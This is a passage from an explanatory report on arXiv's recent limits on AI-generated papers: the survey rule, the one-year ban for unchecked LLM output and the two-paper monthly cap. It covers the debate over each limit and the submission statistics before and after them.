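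Some servers adjust their checks to the paper. ASAPbio, which promotes preprints in biology, explains that the medical server medRxiv screens more strictly than the biology server bioRxiv because misleading health research can endanger the public. SSRN, which began in the social sciences, has rules on AI use that apply to all content, whoever submits it. *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* permits help with grammar, translation and literature searches under human review, but AI must not replace the author's intellectual contribution. SSRN's moderators would have the same trouble as arXiv's in telling when AI has replaced that contribution.

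The table compares the servers whose treatment of newcomers is clearest.

| Server | What newcomers must show about themselves | When a moderator sees the paper |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | A claimed paper in the field and an institutional email, or else an endorser | Before posting, once the author has an endorsement |
| SocArXiv | A public ORCID profile with a matching name | Before posting |
| PsyArXiv | Relevant peer-reviewed publications, for some formats | Before posting, since August 2025 |
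| OSF general server | Closed to all new submissions since August 2025 | Not applicable |

Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, considers vouching reasonable for arXiv but thinks it could exclude legitimate authors if smaller servers required it. Size probably explains much of the difference. In most of arXiv's fields, a newcomer can choose among many possible endorsers. On a server with a few hundred regular authors, a newcomer might find only two or three who work on the same subject, so a single unanswered email could matter a great deal.

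Some of arXiv's endorsement domains are also small. A newcomer to accelerator physics needs an endorser from that field, while a newcomer to mathematics can ask anyone eligible in the whole subject. arXiv could reduce this difference by merging the smallest domains or accepting endorsers from neighbouring ones.

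## The limits arXiv added on surveys, unchecked AI text and frequent submission

The endorsement rule does not affect a professor who already has thirty papers in a field, even if the next one is machine-written. Three other limits apply regardless of an author's publication record. Since 31 October 2025, surveys and position papers in computer science have needed proof of peer review. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked LLM output. Since 1 October 2026, nobody has been allowed to submit more than two papers in a calendar month.

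### What authors may do with AI

None of these rules forbids authors to use an LLM. Authors must report any significant use of one in the paper, as they would any other research tool, such as an instrument or software, and must not list it as an author. Everyone who signs the paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced, including any references a chatbot invented.

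arXiv does not define "significant" and leaves the details to each field's customs for describing methods. A physicist who has Claude correct her commas probably need not mention it, while one who has it derive an equation should.

An AI detector therefore cannot show by itself that authors have broken the rules. Moderators can apply the three newer limits without estimating how much of a paper an LLM wrote.

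### Surveys and position papers

A survey, or review article, summarises existing research on a topic, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Neither needs new results, so an LLM can produce either from published work alone. arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* requires that a journal or conference peer-review and accept such a paper before the author submits it to arXiv's computer science section.

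The author has to include documentation of the acceptance, and arXiv says it will probably reject a paper without it. 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted arXiv's complaint that it was getting hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder, which covers AI news, adds that review articles used to be rare and of high quality.

arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. It had never promised to take surveys or position papers, but moderators let some in when the subject was of academic interest and they knew the author. That discretion worked while there were few of them. It also favoured well-known people, and the new requirement is fairer in that one respect, since an unknown author with an acceptance letter now has what arXiv asks for.

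Moderators decide whether a paper counts as a survey. The distinction isn't always obvious, because nearly every research paper summarises earlier work before presenting its own. An author could add a small experiment to forty pages of summary and call the result research, but a moderator who disagrees can decline the paper. The author isn't banned and can resubmit with proof of acceptance, though arXiv warns people whose papers it has declined to expect closer scrutiny next time. Appeals may not help much, because arXiv sometimes requires journal acceptance before it will consider one.

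The rule covers only computer science, so a review of superconductors submitted to condensed matter goes through ordinary moderation. arXiv has said other fields may adopt the same practice if they see a similar rise in LLM-written reviews.

Some computer scientists object that many good surveys will never appear in a journal or conference because they exceed the limits on pages or references. A survey of 300 papers on a fast-moving topic is useful partly because it is long and recent, and it would no longer be recent after a year of peer review. An AI-generated survey that fits the page limit is more likely to meet arXiv's condition than a thorough one that is too long.

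One defence of the rule is that judging a survey requires reading it, which journal referees do and arXiv's moderators mostly don't. Authors can also post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their surveys there and get a permanent identifier at once, but that helps only people at Stanford. Critics have suggested a separate arXiv category for unreviewed surveys. This would keep them public and easy to ignore, but volunteers would still have to moderate hundreds of them a month, which is the work arXiv wanted to get rid of.

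Proof of acceptance is also only as reliable as the conference that gives it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, mentions a recent preprint on paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell places in the author list. It found that they had offered many papers for sale before the papers were submitted to conferences. Someone who buys a survey and gets it into a weak conference can document its acceptance as easily as anyone else.

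### A year's ban for unchecked AI output

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in an X thread that 404 Media reproduced. He restated the existing rule that authors are responsible for whatever an AI tool puts into their paper, then set out the penalty for a submission with "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors had not checked an LLM's output. In such a case, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

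His examples of such evidence included hallucinated references and remarks from the LLM to its user that the authors had forgotten to delete, such as an offer to change the summary it had just written. He also mentioned a note saying that the data in a table were illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers. A paper submitted with that note still in it contains made-up results, even if someone ran the experiment.

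The trigger is much narrower than bad AI writing. Neither a high classifier score nor a missing step in a proof meets it. A reference to a real work with a garbled title or wrong year shouldn't meet it either, since people made those mistakes long before LLMs.

arXiv looks for offending papers with a detection algorithm, according to CERN Courier (2026), and readers can file a complaint under its code of conduct about a paper that is already public. So the ban, unlike the other limits, can reach an author after moderation has failed. Staff have to judge each case, and authors can appeal.

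#### Coming back after the ban

Dietterich wrote that after the year, an author's submissions would first have to be accepted at "a reputable peer-reviewed venue". He gave no end date for this requirement. Ars Technica (2026) reported it as permanent but noted that arXiv's leadership had not yet replied to a request for confirmation.

Two months later, Sigurðsson, the scientific director, gave CERN Courier a milder account. He said a suspended author can request reinstatement after the year. In "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will then ask for work that has already passed peer review. After three such submissions, arXiv typically imposes "no further restraint".

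The two versions would have quite different effects on an author whose ban began on 1 June 2026 and who gets two papers a year through peer review. Under Dietterich's wording, she could return in June 2027, but for the rest of her career a journal or conference would have to accept each paper before she could post it. On Sigurðsson's account, she might face no condition. If she did, she could submit the two papers accepted during her ban and then a third, and be free of the requirement by the end of 2027. She would have to ask for reinstatement, though, because he does not describe it as automatic.

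Sigurðsson's version is later and more detailed, so it is probably closer to what arXiv does. Even the penalty in that version is heavy for computer scientists. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in computer science a complete paper on arXiv can itself be "a status-conferring accomplishment". A doctoral student who can't post to arXiv for a year may lose much of her visible record just before she applies for jobs.

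#### Who answers for a co-author's mistake

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for collaborations of thousands. There it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration, which can find out which member posted the paper without clearance. arXiv flags that person for close inspection and may suspend them as well. If a submitter has added people without their knowledge, arXiv treats this as misconduct by the submitter and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned.

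Vitomir Kovanovic, who studies learning technology at Adelaide University, argues in ScienceAlert that punishing all of a paper's authors together doesn't fit how people now do research. In a paper with dozens of authors, each specialist trusts the others to do their part. If one of them pastes in a false reference, banning them all "seems harsh". He adds that arXiv has no equivalent ban for people who push discredited theories or argue illogically.

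His complaint is strongest for mid-sized teams. The exception for huge collaborations does not obviously cover a paper with 25 authors, perhaps only two of whom looked at the reference list. But any of the 25 could have looked, and punishing only the guilty author would require arXiv, which already refuses to settle authorship disputes, to identify that author. Moderators do reject papers that advance discredited theories, and whether an argument is bad is usually more a matter of judgment than whether a reference exists.

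#### Whether arXiv can enforce it

Richardson welcomed the attempt but doubted it would work. Zhao and colleagues estimate that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references reach arXiv every year. Judging every case and answering every appeal would be "quite onerous" for staff, but pursuing only a few would give authors little reason to stop.

Some arithmetic supports him. If only one offending paper in every 100 led to a year's ban, the penalty would average less than four days per offending paper. But checking 30 references takes about an hour, and for a researcher who depends on arXiv, that hour is worth spending to avoid a 1% risk of losing access for a year. The threat could therefore work on careless people even with little enforcement, as long as they have heard of it.

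The ban probably works less well against deliberate fraud. Abalkina supports it because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, and because research has many rules but few ways to enforce them. But a paper mill can check its references against a database before delivering the paper. Most of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues found were in lists that were otherwise real, which looks more like the work of ordinary authors in a hurry.

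Kovanovic would rather have AI systems check every reference list and a person review whatever they flag. This would catch more papers than waiting for complaints, but even a low error rate would create a lot of work. If each paper had 30 references, the 40,363 submissions of September 2026 contained about 1.2 million. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of them would leave people some 12,000 real references to look up. arXiv could instead show the flagged references to the author at upload and ask for corrections. That would save staff time and keep many false references off the site, but it would also help a careless author remove the evidence that nobody had checked the rest of the paper.

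### What the screening software looks for

arXiv's software already does some of the sorting. A quality-assurance tool, like a moderator, can flag a submission so that arXiv holds it for review. Many of these papers end in rejection, but a flag doesn't settle the matter.

Ginsparg has been building prototypes of further detectors, which Singh describes in general terms. They measure a text's density and its pattern of stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". People who write in a field use these words at fairly steady rates without thinking about it, so an unusual pattern can reveal text from another source. The prototypes also check for the bullet-point structure of a slide presentation, which LLMs tend to produce, and for slight traces of machine translation, which can reveal that someone has pasted in whole paragraphs.

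Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A Brazilian chemist who writes in Portuguese and translates her paper with software will leave traces of machine translation, but the chemistry may be excellent. Ginsparg's detectors are therefore meant to flag papers for a closer look, and a person then decides. Because arXiv permits AI-assisted writing, that person has to judge whether the paper contains research that someone in the field could use.

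Detection errors are another reason to have a person check flagged papers. In a month with 40,000 submissions, a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written paper in 100 would flag about 400 of them. Holding these for a second look would delay them by a few days, but rejecting them automatically would give hundreds of people good grounds for appeal every month.

Software that could follow an argument might help moderators more, since fluent but empty papers usually lack one. Kovanovic thinks AI can already do quick sense-checks of a paper's statistics. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv does not lack possible tools, but testing them and fitting them into a system that runs every day is difficult.

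### Two papers a month

Boboris called the monthly cap "a stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Until October 2026, moderators limited unusually prolific submitters case by case. They could do so because there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, but AI has made that limit hard to identify.

Submitters in every field may now make at most two new submissions per calendar month and have at most three active at any time. arXiv can still ask a particular author to submit less.

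Rejected papers count towards the limit of two, since a moderator spends time on them too. A paper that the author deletes before announcement doesn't count, so an author who notices a serious mistake that evening can delete the paper and resubmit. New versions of an existing paper fall under a separate, looser limit of one a week, which applies only after the fifth version.

The limit of three active papers matters mainly when moderation is slow. Suppose a mathematician submits two papers in October and moderators put both on hold. Held papers don't use up the next month's allowance, so she is allowed two more submissions in November. But if both October papers are still active, she can submit only one more until arXiv has dealt with one of the three.

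#### Why the cap counts submitters

arXiv counts submissions because they are what takes up moderators' time, and every submission has exactly one submitter. A paper with 3,000 authors passes through moderation once, like a paper with one. If arXiv counted authors instead, a particle physics collaboration that posts 60 papers a year would put about five a month on every member's record, and would have to stop in the second week of most months. A supervisor with ten productive students would have the same trouble. A stranger could also use up someone's allowance by adding their name to a bad paper.

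Because the limit applies to each submitter, a group can divide its uploads among its members. Five co-authors with five accounts can submit ten papers a month between them. In its guidance, arXiv tells co-authors to coordinate who submits. The astrophysicist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper (2026), expects large collaborations to get round the limit this way.

Each submitter needs an endorsement in the field, so a group with one endorsed member can submit only two papers a month. But if that member posts one paper with four university colleagues, all four could qualify for automatic endorsement once they claim the paper, which would raise the group's limit to ten a month. This is convenient for honest laboratories, but paper mills could also use it.

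The cap may also increase endorsement requests. An adviser who used to upload all her students' papers now has only two submissions a month to share among them, so more students will have to submit for themselves.

#### Fitting science to moderators' time

The day after the cap took effect, the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) published the fullest attack on it, *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*. Her main objection is that arXiv has restricted the flow of science to fit its volunteers' available hours. She argues that AI tools and automated laboratories now let some researchers get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. In her view, a limit based on how fast people used to write papers makes the public record fall behind, and the quickest researchers reach it first.

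She also thinks the cap is poorly targeted. arXiv says a small share of authors causes most of the trouble, yet the limit applies to everyone. A paper mill can avoid the limit by rotating its submitters. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to plan around it, as does a student posting thesis chapters. Because a rejection uses half the month's allowance, a cautious author may hold back an odd or early result that belongs on a preprint server.

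Dietterich, who by October chaired arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, defended the cap in a statement that Gault (2026) quoted. He said that people who submit many low-quality papers take a disproportionate share of moderators' time, and that good papers can wait "for days or weeks as a result". This answers Avasthi's main point well, because volunteers' time already limited how fast papers could appear. Without a cap, papers waited in a queue, and a person who sent 20 poor papers lengthened it for everybody else.

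The limit on frequent submission also causes most honest authors little trouble. The laboratory with three papers can have a second co-author upload one of them. The student can post two chapters in March and one in April. Only productive researchers who work alone have a real grievance, because they have no co-authors to share the uploads. Mathematics has more such researchers than most fields.

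Avasthi makes a stronger point when she asks why arXiv didn't target the small group it complains about. It could have allowed, say, five papers a month to authors with a clean record and one to authors with several recent rejections. That would require more rules and cause more disputes, and newcomers would start with the lowest limit. But arXiv has the data to do this, and it has promised only to monitor and adjust, without giving criteria for lifting the uniform cap.

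The two sides also disagree about what a preprint is for. arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of salami papers, which split one study into several publications. Avasthi values small pieces of work because a negative result or a single figure with its data might help another laboratory long before a polished paper appears. Some small pieces do help in this way, but readers have to find them among 40,000 papers a month, and a study split into ten papers is harder to use than one complete paper.

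Instead of the cap, she proposes that authors attach records of their work, such as raw data, code, laboratory protocols and version histories. Papers with these records would go through quickly, and papers without them could wait for a closer look. Machines would check whether the statistics follow from the deposited data. She argues that this would be little extra work for honest researchers, who produce the records anyway, while faking them on a large scale would be hard.

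This is probably better than a cap for experimental science in the long run. It would do little for a theorist, whose work may leave no record except drafts. Faking may also be easier than she expects, because an AI agent that can write a paper can also write code and invent the data for it to analyse. Such checks would still make empty papers harder to produce. arXiv says it wants better tools too, so the dispute is largely about who should bear the burden until it has them.

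### Which papers each rule stops

The table sets out how the three limits apply to common kinds of unwanted paper. In each case the submitter already has an endorsement.

| Unwanted paper | Survey rule | One-year ban | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated survey in computer science, never peer reviewed | Stops it if a moderator recognises it as a survey | Applies only if it contains clear evidence, such as false references | No effect on the first two a month |
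| Generated survey in physics | Doesn't apply | As above | As above |
| Research paper with invented references or leftover chatbot remarks | Doesn't apply | Applies if software, a moderator or a reader notices | No effect on the first two a month |
| Ten slices of one study from a single account | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if the authors checked the text | Spreads them over five months |
| Ten slices of one study from five co-authors' accounts | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if the authors checked the text | No effect |
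| Fluent research paper with real references and no sound argument | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | No effect on the first two a month |

The last row describes the kind of paper that worried Ginsparg in 2025. Its author already has an endorsement, perhaps from when a university email address was enough to get one. He asks an LLM for a research paper, looks up the references, deletes any remarks the LLM addressed to him and states in the text that he used AI. He can submit two such papers a month, or 24 a year, without breaking the survey rule, risking the ban or exceeding the cap. arXiv can still reject each paper for lack of substance, but only if a moderator reads far enough to notice that it has no argument.

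## What happened to submissions after the rule

arXiv's monthly total kept rising after the endorsement rule took effect in January 2026. By September it was more than half as large again as a year earlier, and it rose further in October, the first month of the two-paper cap.

| Month | New papers | Newest limit in force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | None of the recent ones |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | None of the recent ones |
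| September 2025 | about 26,000 | None of the recent ones |
| March 2026 | over 30,000 | Endorsement rule (January) |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | One-year ban (May) |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | Two-paper cap (October) |
| November 2026 | at least 41,300 | Two-paper cap (October) |

Boboris gave the exact September figures when she announced the cap. The September 2025 figure comes from Singh, the March figure from Physics Today, and the October figure from Times Higher Education.

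The November figure is an inference from arXiv's paper numbers. arXiv numbers each month's papers in sequence, and the paper *TextCraft* (2026) has a November number of about 41,300, so arXiv must have announced at least that many papers in November. Some of them may have been submitted in October, because a paper gets its number in the month arXiv announces it, according to *Availability of submissions*.

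Submissions doubled between 2016 and 2024, growing by a little under 10% a year. They then nearly doubled again in two years, growing by about 26% in the first and 55% in the second. Avasthi sees the earlier doubling as a sign that preprints were succeeding and thinks only the speed is new. Peter Coles, writing as telescoper, calls the current growth alarming and blames AI for most of it.

The rise was also uneven. arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July, according to a Nature report relayed by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). Roughly 10,000 of the year's 14,000 extra papers therefore came after July. The endorsement rule hadn't changed since January, so it is a poor explanation for a jump in September, unless many people had just learned how to get around it. New AI tools and the start of the academic year seem more likely causes.

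September's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Split equally among arXiv's nearly 30 employees, that would be about 14 each per working day, though volunteer moderators handle some. One month's figure doesn't show whether tickets are growing faster than papers. The endorsement rule may add tickets, since newcomers now have reason to write in about claiming an old paper or about a university email address that is no longer enough to let them submit.

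### Which fields grew

arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. Both Avasthi and Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, attribute that figure to arXiv's announcement of the cap. Gault applied it to computer science as a whole, which can't be right. Computer science already supplied about half of arXiv's papers in 2025, on Elazar and Antoniak's estimates, so six times its 2024 level would exceed the total for the entire server.

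An economist who blogs as paulgp found much slower growth in other arXiv categories. *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* compares yearly growth in 2022–24 with 2024–26. Growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics, while it stayed at 18% in machine learning, a category close to cs.AI. At 18% a year, a category grows by 39% in two years. Some authors may now choose cs.AI for papers they would once have listed under machine learning, which would make the sixfold figure a poor measure of the growth in research. A two-year average can also hide a jump in the last few months.

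According to the same post, counting papers by when they were last updated, rather than when they were first posted, makes recent growth look larger than it is. arXiv records both dates, and a count that uses the later one treats a 2023 paper revised in August 2026 as new.

Outside computer science, Contaldi found a break in the submission trend between December 2025 and February 2026. Since then, submissions with no computer science listing have been 17% above their earlier trend. The AI categories show no such break, although they were already growing quickly. Mathematics has the largest excess, with submissions doubling within a year, and the excess declines from formal and theoretical fields to experimental ones.

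Contaldi links the break to the release of AI models that can work on their own for long periods. The ranking of fields by growth fits this explanation, since a theorist can finish a paper using only an AI system, while an experimenter still has to run an experiment. But the fields that grew most are not always those whose researchers report using AI most, so the link is less direct than this suggests.

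The clearest change was a rise in single-author papers. Mathematics and condensed matter had 70% more of them than a year earlier. Quantitative biology had 44% more, although it produced fewer papers overall. Experimental particle physics had no such rise. The endorsement rule should have reduced single-author papers, since it is hardest on newcomers who write alone. Either people who already had endorsements wrote most of the additional papers, or many solo newcomers found endorsers.

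### Why the total is a poor test of the rule

The published total leaves out most of the papers that arXiv wanted to stop, so the table does not show that the endorsement rule failed.

On 12 March 2026, arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions*, listed a total of 2,980,812 submissions since 1991. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv had migrated from elsewhere gives 2,983,243, exactly the number of articles available on the site. The submission count therefore appears to include only accepted papers. If so, the total does not change when the endorsement rule blocks a paper that moderators would have rejected anyway.

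Moderators were rejecting 2,400 papers a month when Nature reported on the problem early in 2026. Suppose that without the rule, newcomers would have sent a fifth more poor papers than that in September 2026, or 2,880. Even if the rule stopped 80% of them, which would be a remarkable success, it would have kept out only 2,304 papers. Total submissions grew by about 14,000 between September 2025 and September 2026, six times the number kept out.

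If moderators would have missed all 2,304 submissions, the September total without the rule would have been about 42,700 instead of 40,363. Both totals are records, so a graph of either would make the rule look like a failure. If moderators would have caught them all, the total would have been 40,363 with or without the rule, and the rule would have changed only the moderators' workload.

Measuring the rule's effect from totals would also require a guess at how many papers arXiv would have received in September 2026 without it. Long-term growth of about 9% a year gives roughly 28,300, and the previous year's faster growth gives about 32,900. The actual figure is far above both, so on either guess the rule would appear to have increased submissions, which makes no sense. Something else was changing at the same time, and the break in the trend that Contaldi identified falls in the same weeks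 that arXiv was introducing the rule.

A rise in papers is not necessarily a rise in poor papers. Torres points to a warning that future paper mills in mathematics will produce correct proofs instead of fraudulent ones. Each paper with such a proof would add one to the total, just as a paper with an important theorem would.

A better test would compare the number of first-time submitters in a field, and the number of their papers that moderators rejected, before and after the rule. Suppose there were 3,000 first-time submitters a month, each with one paper, and 600 of the papers were poor. If the rule cut this to 1,500 papers, 300 of them poor, it would have halved these submissions without selecting for quality. If only 60 of the 1,500 were poor, it would have selected well. The number of first-time submitters would be the same in both cases, so arXiv would also need the rejection figures.

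arXiv would also need to know how many endorsement requests succeed. A fall in first-time submitters could mean that people looked for an endorser and failed, that they had a co-author upload the paper, or that they never tried. Only people in the last two groups could be missing from the count of failed requests, and a co-author's upload is hardly a loss to science.

Only mathematics had the rule for six weeks, so arXiv could also check whether poor papers from first-time submitters fell in mathematics relative to physics during that period. The result would need careful interpretation, because submissions were about to grow most in mathematics.

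### Newcomers in January, prolific authors in October

arXiv's account of who was causing the trouble changed during the year. When the endorsement rule came in, Wijers spoke of very junior, unskilled people, and Ginsparg had already said that the surge came primarily from new submitters. In October, Dietterich said in the statement that Gault quoted that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were sending many low-quality papers. Boboris added that repositories everywhere were seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author.

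People who can't get a new account endorsed may be posting machine-written papers through colleagues whose accounts are already endorsed. If enough people did this, the rule would have limited poor papers from newcomers, while others kept arriving through authors it doesn't cover.

Newcomers also become established authors. Someone who qualified to submit with a university email address in the summer of 2025, and has since posted twenty more poor papers, would have fitted Ginsparg's description in 2025 and Dietterich's in 2026. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that authors whose papers had hallucinated references had caught up with their peers in output by 2025.

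Both descriptions may also have been true all along. Suppose that in one month 1,000 newcomers send one poor paper each, and 100 established authors send 15 each. Newcomers are then 91% of the people sending poor papers, but established authors send 60% of the papers. Someone looking at accounts would see a problem with newcomers, while a moderator working through the queue would keep seeing the same names. People also tend to talk about whichever group is affected by the rule they are explaining, which is newcomers for a rule on newcomers and prolific submitters for a cap.

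The change can be fully explained by newcomers becoming established authors and by the difference between counting people and counting papers. The two statements could both be true even if the rule had not pushed poor papers from one group to the other.

Contaldi's figures for mathematics don't contradict Boboris, because both the number of authors and the output per author rose. The larger number of authors accounted for two-thirds of the growth. If a field doubles in that way, the number of authors rises by about two-thirds and output per author by about a fifth (1.67 × 1.2 ≈ 2). Contaldi's figures cover only papers that arXiv accepted, whereas Dietterich was complaining about low-quality ones, many of which moderators presumably reject.

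Researchers with secure positions are also writing more. The US National Bureau of Economic Research lets only its affiliated economists post in its working-paper series. According to paulgp, the series grew 5% a year in 2022–24 and 9% a year in 2024–26. Outsiders can't have caused that increase, so an endorsement rule would not have prevented it.

### How 42,000 papers fit under the cap

The cap applies to each person and does not limit arXiv's total. At two papers each, 21,076 people could produce October's total of 42,152. The number of submitters must be higher, since many people send only one paper in a month and rejected papers count toward the cap but not the total.

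The cap's effect on the total depends on how many people were submitting more than two papers. Suppose that 30,000 people submitted September's papers, of whom 24,000 sent one, 5,000 sent two and the other 1,000 sent the remaining 6,363. Limiting those 1,000 people to two each would remove 4,363 papers, or about 11%. If their co-authors uploaded the surplus instead, as Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland warns they might in 澎湃新闻's report, the total wouldn't fall at all.

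October's total was 4% above September's, a much smaller rise than the one before it. The cap may have held submissions back, but one month is too little to tell, and the rise should be compared with September-to-October changes in earlier years. By late October, nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to appear, about three days' worth at that month's rate. Sigurðsson conceded that the cap had also slowed the release of many good papers.

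Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University thinks the limit won't hold back research, because two preprints a month is already a lot of work. SocArXiv allows one submission a week, about twice arXiv's limit. Its head, Philip Cohen, accepts that an author may have a good reason to upload three papers at once, but says a rapid series is more often a sign of AI slop.

Prolific authors told Times Higher Education in November that their output could be explained. That is quite possible, because the head of a large laboratory may be an author on ten papers in a month and upload none of them. The cap doesn't affect her, and she isn't necessarily among the people Dietterich had in mind. A count of author names would show the same total for someone who uploads ten thin papers alone.

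*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) classes mathematicians as high-output if their names appear on at least five new papers between January and August, well below the 16 that the cap would let one person upload in that time. To separate newcomers from returning authors, the study checks whether the same name appeared on papers in the same months of the two previous years. It therefore counts a mathematician who changes her name as a newcomer, and treats the papers of two people who share a name as one person's work. arXiv's own records avoid this problem for submitters because they link every upload to an account.
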